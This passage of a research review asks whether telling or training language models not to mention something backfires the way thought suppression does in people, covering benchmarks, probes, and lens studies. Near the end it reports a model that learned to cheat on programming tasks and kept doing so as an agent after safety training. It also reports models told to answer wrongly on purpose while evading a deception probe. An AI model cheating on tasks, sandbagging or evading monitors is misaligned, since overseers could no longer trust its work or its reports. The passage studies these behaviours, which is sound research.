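| Second task: remember three words | +0.2 | −1.3 | −6.5 |
| Second task: count the word "the" | −6.1 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Second task: multiply 34 by 26 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −6.4 |
| Statements from different problems mixed together | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| Part of the problem left to be inferred | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |

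The memory task is closest to the load in Wegner's experiments. The model has to remember "tiger, red, July" and give the words at the end. The task made almost no difference in maths and little in chains. A student who stops rehearsing a nine-digit number will soon forget it, but the three words stay in the prompt, so the model can still attend to them. The memory task did reduce accuracy on analogies, though the models got fewer than half of those right even without it.

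Mixing up the statements lowered accuracy far more, from 89.5% to 55.1% in maths. But this makes the main task harder to follow rather than adding a task that competes with it. The drop shows that the models struggle to put scattered information back in order, which is different from running out of a shared resource.

Presentation affects larger models too. Gupta and colleagues also added irrelevant text to questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. Average scores for four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell by 27 points out of 100 on the contracts and 22 on the papers.

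Gupta and colleagues also looked for a common sign of load inside the models. For each model, they trained a small classifier on 30 measures of its activations to distinguish high-load prompts from low-load versions of the same problem. They then left each kind of load out of the training in turn and tested the classifier on it. The classifier recognised extra distractors well and scrambled statements moderately well, but did little better than chance on second tasks, similar distractors or underspecified wording. They conclude that no single internal direction captures every kind of load.

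Making the problems themselves harder lowered accuracy by 16.9 points in maths and 56.6 in analogies, but barely changed the classifier's score. This counts against the idea that every demand draws on the same limited resource, although such a resource might exist without showing up in these 30 measures.

CogLoadBench measures accuracy, so it can't show whether any of these loads would weaken avoidance. It does show that a task that loads a person may not load a model. If a trained model is given nine digits to remember and shows no ironic effect, the digits may not have loaded it at all.

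### Telling a lapse from an ironic effect

Suppose a chatbot mentions football in 10% of its answers to questions about hobbies, and its developer trains it until it does so in only 1%. Researchers then put the original and trained versions under the same load. The table shows five possible results.

| Untrained model under load | Trained model under load | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | The avoidance holds |
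| 10% | 6% | Lapse |
| 10% | 15% | Immediate enhancement |
| 18% | 15% | Lapse |
| 4% | 6% | Immediate enhancement |

The last two rows show why the untrained model must also be tested under load. If a confusing prompt leads to longer, rambling answers, both models may mention football more often because they mention more of everything. A trained model that reaches 15% has then lost most of its avoidance, but the training has not backfired, because the untrained model still mentions football more often. Load may also reduce mentions of football, for example by making answers very short. A rate of 6% can then be an ironic effect, even though it is below the original 10%, if the untrained model's rate under load is lower.

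An ironic effect of this size is harder to detect than a lapse. For an 80% chance of detecting the trained model's rise from 1% to 6%, researchers would need about 210 answers in each condition. They would need about 680 in each to distinguish 15% from 10%. A small study could easily show that avoidance weakens under load without showing whether the training backfired.

The training might also have made the model more erratic in general. To check this, the developer could use the same method to train another copy to avoid cooking. If that copy also mentions football in 15% of its answers under load, suppressing football did not cause the increase.

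### Rebound and priming by mention

Suppose a tester forbids football for ten questions, then tells the model that any hobby is fine. The model now mentions football in 14% of its answers, compared with 10% in a conversation that never had a ban. The difference could be a rebound, but it could also arise because only the conversation with the ban already contains the word "football".

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment, and it is a form of priming by mention. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) gives an example in which a true but irrelevant fact containing "Tokyo" makes a model more likely to give that word as the answer to a later question, when the correct answer is Beijing.

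*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies of entrainment measured only the next token, although the effect builds up over a whole sentence. It finds that entrainment affects a model's stated opinions as well as its factual answers. A ban that quotes a stereotype might therefore make the model more likely to express it, whether or not the ban triggers any monitoring.

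The tester can check for priming with a third conversation that mentions football as often as the first but never forbids it. If the model again brings up football in 14% of its answers, priming explains the whole increase. If the figure is 10%, the ban probably caused a 4-point rebound.

Priming can be mistaken for immediate enhancement in the same way. Suppose the model mentions football in 10% of its answers when the prompt does not mention football, 20% when the prompt includes a neutral sentence about football, and 12% while a ban on the topic is in force. The ban is working, because it removes 8 of the 10 points that the word itself adds. It would seem to have backfired if we compared it only with the 10% rate.

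Distracting text can cause a similar problem even if it leaves out the forbidden word. Niu and colleagues found that meaning affects the strength of entrainment, so a passage about stadiums and goalkeepers could well make "football" more likely. A researcher who uses this passage as load also has to show it to a model without the ban or the training, as a control. Models that write out their reasoning can also prime themselves, since a note such as "I must not mention football" adds the word to the text again.

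Niu and colleagues also identified attention heads that contribute to entrainment. When they switched these heads off, the effect became much weaker and the output moved towards what the model would have produced without the distracting text. Researchers could switch off the same heads as a further check on an apparent rebound. Priming is a less likely explanation if the rebound persists, but a rebound that disappears is harder to interpret, because the heads might also help the model follow the ban.

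With trained avoidance, lifting the prohibition means undoing the training. Some developers store the results of training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can remove. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the chatbot goes back to mentioning football in 10% of its answers and no rebound is possible. If the developer instead retrains the model to mention football again and the rate rises to 20%, the new training may have caused the whole increase. To check, the developer would have to give the original model the same retraining. If the original then reached 16%, the 4-point gap between the two models would be evidence of a rebound.

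## Models told in the prompt not to mention something

A ban in a prompt is easier to study than trained avoidance, because a researcher can delete the ban and see what the model does without it. The most direct search for an ironic effect of such bans is *Don't Think of the White Bear*, which tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts. It concludes that a model becomes more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. But the experiment mainly shows that a word is more likely soon after it appears in a ban than much later, which would probably also be true of a word that nobody had forbidden.

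### "Do not mention sheep"

Each prompt gives a topic, forbids one word and then adds filler text. For example, a prompt might contain a request for text about farm animals, an instruction not to mention sheep, and then a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers then measure the probability the model assigns to "sheep" as the next token after the filler.

The filler serves as the load and ranges from nothing to 1,024 tokens, doubling in length at each step. Semantic filler is coherent text on the topic that leaves out the forbidden word. Syntactic filler is grammatical but has little content, and repetitive filler restates the surrounding text.

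The main score compares the word's probability after a given amount of filler with its probability after the most filler:

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Here $X$ is the forbidden word and $\ell$ is the length of the filler, as a percentile of the lengths used with that model. The baseline $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the average log-probability of the word in the 5% of cases with the longest filler. The score is in bits, and each additional bit doubles the word's probability relative to the baseline. If "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 50 straight after the ban and 1 in 1,600 after the longest filler, the score straight after the ban is 5 bits. The paper counts any positive score as rebound.

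The table gives the average score over the whole range of filler lengths, in bits, with negative values counted as zero.

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| LFM2-350M | 2.09 | 2.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.89 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Bloom-560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| OPT-2.7B | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
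| Qwen3-14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 4.06 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The paper reports that semantic filler produces the strongest rebound and repetition the weakest. This is true of the averages across models (2.7 bits for semantic filler, 2.2 for the remaining condition and 1.5 for repetition), but semantic filler scores highest in only five of the nine models, and repetition scores highest in Bloom-560M.

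The paper also reports that rebound lasts longer in models that distinguish more sharply between neutral and negative statements about the same concept, with a correlation of about 0.44. If that figure comes from nine models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong about a quarter of the time.

### What the score measures

According to the abstract in the NeurIPS conference listing, rebound "intensifies with longer or semantic distractors". The part about length is hard to reconcile with the score, which has to average zero at the longest filler because the baseline is taken there. The score also falls early, dropping to half its peak by the 23rd percentile of length in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler. Since the lengths double at each step, that is probably no more than a sentence or two of filler. The statistical model includes a term for load, which could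 have tested the claim directly, but the published regression tables list only the differences between models. The abstract of a later version, in the University of California's eScholarship repository, keeps the findings about semantic filler and repetition but omits the claim about length.

The score can be high straight after a ban simply because the prompt mentions the word. If the prompt said "My uncle keeps sheep" instead of "Do not mention sheep", the word "sheep" would probably still be more likely in the next sentence than a thousand tokens later, and the score would show a rebound without any ban.

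The choice of models strengthens this suspicion. GPT-2 Small, Pythia, Bloom, OPT and GPT-NeoX are base models, not trained to follow instructions. They may have picked up some sense of what a ban means from their training text, but there is little reason to expect them to obey one. If suppression were the cause, the effect should be weak in these models. Yet three of them (GPT-NeoX, Bloom and OPT) have the highest scores of all the models across the three kinds of filler.

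A second score avoids some of these problems by comparing two prompts with the same amount of filler:

$$S(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(X \mid c_{\text{neu}}(L)) - \log p(X \mid c_{\text{sup}}(L))\big]$$

The prompt $c_{\text{sup}}(L)$ contains the ban, which the neutral prompt $c_{\text{neu}}(L)$ omits. A negative score means that the ban has made the word more likely. This comparison is better because fading over distance alone no longer produces a rebound. But the template names the word only in the ban, so the neutral prompt apparently leaves out the word as well as the instruction. A negative score could therefore come entirely from the priming effect of mentioning the word. The paper's main results use the first score.

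Filler is also an odd form of load. In Wegner's experiments, people held a number in memory while suppressing a thought. Filler is more like telling a student not to think of a bear, reading her a story about something else and then testing her. The story adds a delay, and ironic process theory makes no particular prediction about delay as long as she keeps trying to suppress the thought.

GPT-OSS-20B hardly shows the effect. With repetition, its score did not rise meaningfully above zero, so the forbidden word was no more likely shortly after the ban than at the end of the longest filler. We would expect this pattern from a lapse, in which the ban works at first and then fades. The paper suggests that the model's training on synthetic data or its architecture might explain the difference. But GPT-OSS-20B was also among the worst at distinguishing neutral statements from negative ones, so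 it may have handled these plain-text prompts badly.

### The attention heads behind the effect

The paper also examines individual attention heads in one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and more than 1,000 heads. The researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how the forbidden word's score changed. If the word became less likely without a head, that head had been amplifying it.

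In a typical case, 15 to 20 attention heads accounted for at least 80% of the effect, and most heads made almost no difference. The head with the largest effect changed the word's score by about 4 logits, which changes its odds by a factor of about 55. Heads in the first eight layers tended to suppress the word. The strongest suppressors were in layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers in layers 12 to 17. The paper describes this as an internal struggle in which the model begins to follow the instruction and then partly reverses course.

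The suppressing heads could correspond to Wegner's operating process and the amplifying heads to his monitoring process, but only if filler weakens the suppressors more than the amplifiers. The paper only speculates about how different fillers might affect the heads. The amplifiers may also have nothing to do with bans. Niu and colleagues found heads that make recently mentioned words more likely whatever the context, and such heads would amplify "sheep" after a ban too. Switching off the amplifiers in a prompt that mentions sheep without banning the word would show whether they respond to the ban or only to the word.

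### When a ban makes a word more likely

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one natural one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana first measured how likely that word was without a ban, then told the model not to use the word anywhere in its answer and drew 16 answers to each question. The experiment is a corrected rerun of a January 2026 paper whose measurements contained several errors.

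The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when its probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more. The ban still had most of its effect on the high-probability questions, where Rana's averages imply that it cut the word's probability by about 56 percentage points. For the questions where the word was unlikely anyway, the ban left the average almost unchanged.

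An average change near zero can include both rises and falls. The ban raised the word's probability in about 410 of 2,500 questions, including 27% of those where the model's most likely answer broke the ban and 13% of those where it did not. The clearest cases are 62 questions in which the word was unlikely without the ban, but the model gave it when told not to. In these, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. Part of that increase comes from how Rana selected the failures, because an unlikely word must usually gain probability to become the most likely answer. Even so, in nearly all of these questions, the model would have been less likely to give the word if it had not seen the ban.

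This meets a loose definition of backfiring, since the comparison is with no instruction, but it isn't evidence of a monitor. Many of the questions were sentences with a word missing, and some were surreal, with no obvious word for the gap. A ban that names the word the question-writer had in mind gives the model a hint. Rana attributes these failures to priming, but the experiment can't confirm this because it had no prompt that mentioned the word and allowed it. The experiment also didn't vary load.

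In most of the failures, the ban was too weak. It lowered the word's probability by more than 10 points in 40% of them, but not by enough, and had little effect either way in another 33%. Attention to the forbidden word does not explain the failures, since the model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes.

Rana and *Don't Think of the White Bear* also differ on where in the model suppression succeeds or fails. In Rana's account, successes and failures diverged only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. There, attention made the word less likely, while the feed-forward networks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately, made it more likely. In failures, the effect of attention was weaker and that of the feed-forward networks was stronger. The two papers used different models and methods, so both could be right, but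 together they do not establish a general circuit for ironic effects.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes the same difficulty with trained habits, such as models often using bullet points after being strictly told not to. A ban is harder for a model to follow when training has made the banned output its default.

### Problems with "not" and "without"

Some failures that look ironic happen simply because the model handles negation badly. In an early demonstration, *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw an abstract idea without a particular object, such as wisdom without a shoe. The object appeared in about 76% of the images. Few drawings of wisdom would otherwise contain a shoe, so naming it very likely caused it to appear.

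Hwang and colleagues call this the white bear phenomenon. But their analysis suggests that the part of the system that encodes the prompt represents "without a shoe" much as it represents "with a shoe". If so, the shoe appears because the negation is lost in encoding, not because an attempt to suppress it backfires. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) shows the same problem in later versions of Stable Diffusion, where pink elephants and white bears appear despite a separate "negative prompt" against them. A benchmark that includes newer generators gives its main result in its title, *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026).

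Current chatbots have trouble with negation too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models tested gave the same answer as before in 37% to 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. People rarely ask such questions, though, and a model might reasonably take the "not" for a mistake.

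The experiment can't show an ironic effect because it uses only questions that the model answers with "Madrid" when there is no negation, so adding a negation can only lower the rate of that answer. The rate often falls too little, especially when the model is confident of its original answer. This agrees with Rana's finding that bans fail most often on words that were already likely.

Yoon and colleagues also traced what happens in four open models when negation succeeds. Some attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" become less active, other heads strengthen the general idea of a city, and certain neurons make a stock alternative such as "Paris" more likely. In Wegner's theory, the monitoring process would keep "Madrid" ready to watch for it. These models instead weaken its retrieval, and they output "Madrid" when they don't weaken it enough.

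Larger models seem to handle negation better. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 39% to 47% to 63%. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, likewise found that larger models were consistently better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The earlier *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found the reverse, with the smallest version of GPT-neo handling negated facts best. Neither paper tests whether a model obeys a ban. But if understanding negation is part of the problem, failures in small or old models are weak evidence of how larger ones will behave.

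### Saying what to do instead

Prompt writers often replace a ban with a positive instruction. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends asking for three short bullet points rather than forbidding a verbose answer, and keeping prohibitions for hard limits such as not exposing private data. Hwang and colleagues found some support for this in image generation. When they named an object to include instead of the unwanted one, the share of images without the unwanted object rose from 24% to 48%. The prompt still named the unwanted object, so the improvement did not come from removing the mention. In Wegner's second experiment, by contrast, having a red Volkswagen to think about instead did not reliably help students while they were trying to suppress thoughts of a white bear.

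Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested wording more systematically in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They asked for answers of an exact length and worded this requirement in several ways. The table gives the share of answers with the right number of words across eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Wording, for an eight-word answer | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
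| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words. | 40.8% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |

Negative wording often did worse than the plain request, but the double negative in the last row did as well. In a further test with nine models, the plain request succeeded 54.9% of the time and the worst "avoid" version 33.8%. A positive sentence with the number at the end, where the "avoid" version also has it, succeeded only 36.7% of the time, so most of the gap may have little to do with prohibition.

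These results also help distinguish the effect of awkward wording from an ironic effect. Every version names only the permitted number, so priming by mention should, if anything, help the model comply. Where "avoid" does worse here, the cause is unlikely to be priming or a monitoring process that keeps the forbidden thing active.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested two wordings of a rule for coding agents, which write and edit software for a user. The rule was added to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks. One version told the agent to put a certain comment under each function it added or changed, and the other told it never to add or change a function without the comment. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instruction in 71.6% of cases and the prohibition in only 17.3%. Claude Opus 5, the more capable model, followed them in 78.0% and 70.7%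 of cases, a difference that was not significant. The experiment used only one sentence of each kind, and the prohibition was a double negative, so its poor result with Sonnet 5 may not extend to a simple "do not".

Robots show the largest gap between following positive and negative instructions, and the best evidence that training can close it. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), robots trained only on positive instructions carried out 91.6% of positive requests but 12.4% of negated ones, such as a request to put the clothes in the basket but not the socks. In simulation, a training method aimed at negation raised success on negated requests to about 88%, almost exactly the same rate as robots that had seen demonstrations of such requests.

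## Whether a forbidden concept stays active inside the model

When a model obeys an instruction not to mention white bears, its output can't show whether the concept is still active inside it, but researchers can look for the concept in its activations. If the instruction affected the model the way Wegner thought suppression affects people, something like his monitoring process would keep the concept active even while the model obeyed.

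Finding a forbidden concept active inside the model is not enough to show monitoring, because an instruction not to think about bears also mentions bears. That mention could explain the activity unless the instruction makes the concept more active than a neutral sentence about bears does. Most of the published results compare a ban with a prompt that omits the concept or one that asks for it, and neither comparison can distinguish monitoring from priming.

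### Probes on a model told not to mention white bears

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Rebecca Ramnauth and Brian Scassellati of Yale University looked for 17 concepts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The concepts included white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm. The researchers wrote 136 short tasks, such as describing an arctic environment, and gave the model each task in five versions:

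- the task alone
- the task with a request to include the concept
- the task with an order not to mention the concept
- the task with an order not to mention or allude to a description of it, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions"
- the task with an order not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers

For each concept $c$, they trained a probe on sentences that express the concept and on similar sentences that don't. The probe turns the activations $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

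$$f_c(h) = \sigma(w_c^{\top} h + b_c)$$

Training sets the weights $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. On sentences not used in training, the probes were right about 80% of the time. The table gives average scores at several layers, measured at the tokens associated with the concept.

| Layer | Concept left out | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
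|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Forbidden concepts scored far higher than absent ones at every layer and slightly lower than requested ones at most layers. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, requested concepts also scored highest, forbidden ones next and absent ones lowest when the ban used a description. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore claim only that the concept can still be recovered from the activations of a model obeying the ban, not that there is a full white-bear effect.

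The experiment's standard for a full effect is that a ban must produce a higher score than a request. This is as demanding as the concentration control in research on people. A ban could make a concept more active than a neutral mention does but less active than a request does. The experiment has no neutral mention, so it can't show whether this happened.

Most of the score seems to come from the name alone. At layer 0, the first row of the table, the model has not yet combined information from different tokens, so the activations for "bear" are the same whether the prompt forbids bears or requests them. The probe already scores 0.80 there, and under a ban the later layers add at most 0.08.

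In one measurement, the concept was more active after a ban than after a request. When the researchers read only the last token, the average at layer 3 was 0.67 for a ban, 0.37 for a request and 0.39 with the concept left out. But their sample ban ends with "white bear", right next to the token they measured, while their sample request ends with "in the description". This difference in wording probably explains the whole result, since the request scored slightly lower than leaving the concept out, and asking for a bear is unlikely to make the concept less active than not mentioning one.

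When the prompt banned a description of the bear without naming it, the concept still scored 0.67 in the final layer, compared with 0.14 when the prompt left the concept out. Ramnauth and Scassellati argue that shared wording can't account for this. They are right, but a description can activate the concept much as the name can. The study lacks a control prompt stating that a large white mammal lives in arctic regions, without forbidding anything.

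They also found that, contrary to their expectation, the model on average attended slightly less to the concept's tokens under a ban than under a request. Some heads attended more under a ban, mostly in the middle layers, where *Don't Think of the White Bear* also located heads that amplify a forbidden word. The two heads with the largest increases responded more to a ban on the concept than to a ban on something else, but that comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. A head that detects forbidden concepts would produce this pattern, but so might one that attends to any recently named object.

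### Does the concept leak into the text?

The model named the concept in 48.3% of its answers when the prompt requested it, 10.0% when the prompt gave no instruction, 12.3% when the prompt banned something unrelated, and 0% when the prompt banned the concept. The zero may be an artefact, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers that broke the ban from their analysis. They report 375 answers for the ban but 408 for no instruction. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, hardly lower than with no instruction.

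An answer can also stay close to a concept without naming it. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. The researchers scored how similar each answer was in meaning to the concept. Answers under a ban were slightly more similar than answers with no instruction (a difference of 0.012, d = 0.23, p = 0.008). Asking the model for the concept raised the score ten times as much as banning it did.

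This small rise may come from adding any prohibition to the prompt rather than from an ironic effect, perhaps because prohibitions change the length or style of the answers. Telling the model not to mention flowers left its answers closer to white bears than telling it not to mention white bears did, by a margin about as large as the rise (d = 0.26).

The excluded answers also complicate this comparison. Answers that named the concept stayed in the averages for no instruction and for the unrelated ban, which made both groups look closer to the concept. Removing them from every group would probably widen the gap between the ban on the concept and no instruction, and might shrink or reverse the gap between the two bans. The published averages aren't enough to tell whether that second gap would shrink or reverse.

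### Copying a sentence without thinking of aquariums

A bear is relevant to a description of the Arctic whether or not the prompt forbids it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by asking Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The correct output is the same in both cases, so any difference must be internal.

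Lindsey first recorded the activations when a prompt said "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. This gave a concept vector $v$, a list of numbers that stands for what is particular to aquariums. He then compared $v$ with the activations $h_t$ at each token of the copied sentence, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h_t, v) = \frac{h_t \cdot v}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

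The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

The similarity was higher when Lindsey told Claude to think about aquariums than when he told it not to, but even in the second case it was slightly above the baseline from unrelated words. The basic pattern appeared in all the Claude models he tested. It also appeared when, instead of telling Claude to think about the word, he promised a reward for doing so.

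The concept was therefore less active when the model was told not to think about aquariums than when it was told to think about them, but its activity did not fall to zero. Lindsey's simple explanation for the remaining activity is that some attention heads probably draw on earlier words fairly indiscriminately, and so carry a trace of "aquariums" forward to every later token. This would be priming by mention, which does not require a monitoring process.

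In 2026, other researchers repeated the test on open models. One replication used Google's Gemma 3 27B with 50 words and 50 sentences, and added a prompt that never mentioned the word. The model's activations barely differed between being told not to think about a word and getting no mention of it. That difference was at most a tenth of the difference between being told to think about the word and getting no mention of it.

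The same replication used a second model to describe Gemma's activations in ordinary language, and a third to rate how clearly each description referred to the word, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 54.4 when the prompt told Gemma to think about the word. It was 1.2 when the prompt told Gemma not to, which is a very faint trace but still above the 0.04 average when the prompt did not mention the word.

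In four of 2,500 cases, Gemma followed the instruction not to think about a word so thoroughly that it failed to copy the sentence as asked. All four sentences contained or implied the forbidden word. When told not to think about bread, for example, the model rewrote "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" as "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

A broader replication covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 0.3 and 235 billion parameters. All of them represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. When told not to, they stayed close to the baseline, often slightly above it. The gap showed no clear trend with model size. If even very small models show the effect, it probably depends on something simple, such as where attention goes, rather than on a sophisticated ability to inspect and control thoughts.

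The same replication tested whether a model could hide a concept while using it. The researchers told two Qwen3 models to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and to lower the activity that a deception probe would detect. The models kept answering wrongly, and the probe detected the deception about as well as before. Avoiding the concept of aquariums while copying a sentence about a clock is much easier, because the copying doesn't require that concept.

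### A ban compared with a neutral mention

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a version of the copying test that includes the missing control. They measured activity with a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of words the model is more likely to output because of them, immediately or later in the text.

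The lens starts from a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and asks how much this would alter the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. Averaging over a thousand texts gives a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

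The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final activations into scores for words. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from the effect of one particular context. For example, if Claude copies a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the list contains "orange" although the output never does.

The researchers tested four kinds of instruction, each in five to eight wordings. One told Claude to concentrate on a concept, one only mentioned the concept, one called it irrelevant to the task, and one was something like "whatever you do, do not think about X". They counted how often the concept reached the top of the list at any layer and any token of the copied sentence.

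The concept almost never reached the top when the prompt didn't mention it. It did on most trials when the prompt mentioned it neutrally, and only modestly more often when the prompt told Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about the concept gave about the same rate as a neutral mention. This pattern held when the task was naming members of a category or doing mental arithmetic, but not when it was counting the characters in a line, perhaps because that task was hard for the models.

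Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of this research for general readers, likens the result to what happens when people are told not to think of a white bear. It compares the ban with prompts that never mention the concept. The ban makes the concept more active than those prompts do, but so does any other sentence that contains the word. Compared with a neutral mention, the ban had roughly no effect, so this experiment gives no evidence of immediate enhancement.

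The result can't rule out a small effect of the ban. The measure counts a trial as positive if the concept ranks first even once. A neutral mention was already enough for this on most trials, so the ban had little room to raise the rate. A measure of how long or how strongly the concept stays near the top would be more sensitive.

Calling the concept irrelevant worked much better than forbidding it. In every model tested, the rate fell well below that of a neutral mention. So a model can reduce a concept's activity even when the prompt names it, if the wording suggests that the concept won't be needed.

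### Signs of something like monitoring

Another result from the lens fits Wegner's theory better. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about each of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. They often found the word "damn" and words beginning with "fail" near the top of the lens's list, alongside the forbidden concept.

Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model, before post-training. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the post-trained model detects its own failure to keep the thought out, which is roughly what Wegner's monitoring process does.

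The words may instead be a response to the instruction. In stories and jokes, a person told "whatever you do, don't think about it" usually fails at once, and a model trained on many of them may predict failure as soon as the phrase appears. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare trials in which suppression failed with trials in which it succeeded, but the forbidden concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, so there were almost no successes to compare. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that failed suppression causes the words to appear.

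Even if the model detects its failures, Wegner's theory also requires that detecting them makes the forbidden thought more likely. The experiment gives no evidence of such an effect, because the concept was at least as common when the prompt told Claude to think about it as when it told Claude not to.

### A limited space that load could fill

Ironic process theory predicts immediate enhancement only under load, and none of these experiments combined a ban with a demanding second task. Reading a long list of unrelated words might be such a task, because the part of the model that the lens reads seems to have a limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude lists of 80 unrelated words and checked which ones were among the lens's top 25 at each comma. However long the list grew, only about six of the words read so far appeared at any given comma, and only one or two appeared at a single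 layer.

Claude could keep two concepts active while copying a sentence, but it had difficulty keeping a concept active while silently working through a multi-step arithmetic problem. Silent arithmetic is a better candidate for load than filler text or a few words to remember, because the arithmetic and the concept appear to compete for the same space.

Competition for space does not necessarily produce an ironic effect. If arithmetic crowds out other active concepts, it should also crowd out the forbidden concept of a bear, and the ban would then work better under load. The bear concept would become more active only if the arithmetic disrupted whatever suppresses it without disrupting the concept itself. Researchers could test this by giving Claude the same arithmetic with a ban on thinking about the bear, with a neutral mention of the bear, and with no mention of it.

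### What avoidance training leaves behind

With trained avoidance, the prompt doesn't name the forbidden concept, so if the concept stays active, a mention in the prompt can't be the cause. In an influential early study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used DPO to make a small model, GPT-2 Medium, produce less toxic text. They found that the weights that promote toxic words were still in the model after training. The training had changed the activations that reach those weights, so the model used them less often.

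Lee and colleagues described GPT-2's toxic tendency as bypassed rather than removed, and they brought it back with a simple intervention. GPT-2 was already five years old at the time and much smaller than the models behind current chatbots. Their result shows that preference training can leave a tendency in place, but not that it usually does.

A 2026 experiment on a much more capable model supports the same conclusion, though it used a different kind of training. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through about 10,000 tasks to ask questions such as what the most honest action would be. They trained the model only on its answers, which drew on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The model then behaved measurably better on such tasks without interruption, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" were now active inside it as it worked.

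When the researchers removed those concepts from the activations, most of the improvement disappeared. The old tendency had apparently survived, and the new concepts were counteracting it. This inference assumes that removing the concepts would do little harm to a model without this training, but taking away "honest" might make any model behave worse. Unlike avoidance training, this method gave the model something to think about, like the red Volkswagen in Wegner's second experiment, and never presented an unwanted answer as the worse of two.

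Safety training is closer to ordinary avoidance. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model in three stages. They first trained it on documents that describe ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on such tasks, where it learned to cheat, and finally applied RLHF to make it safe. Afterward, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked on programming tasks as an agent.

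Gurnee and colleagues gave each version of this model 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top of the lens's list as the model began its answer. Almost none appeared in a normal model. The words were common after training on the documents and became more common after the reinforcement learning. The safety training made them less common but did not eliminate them.

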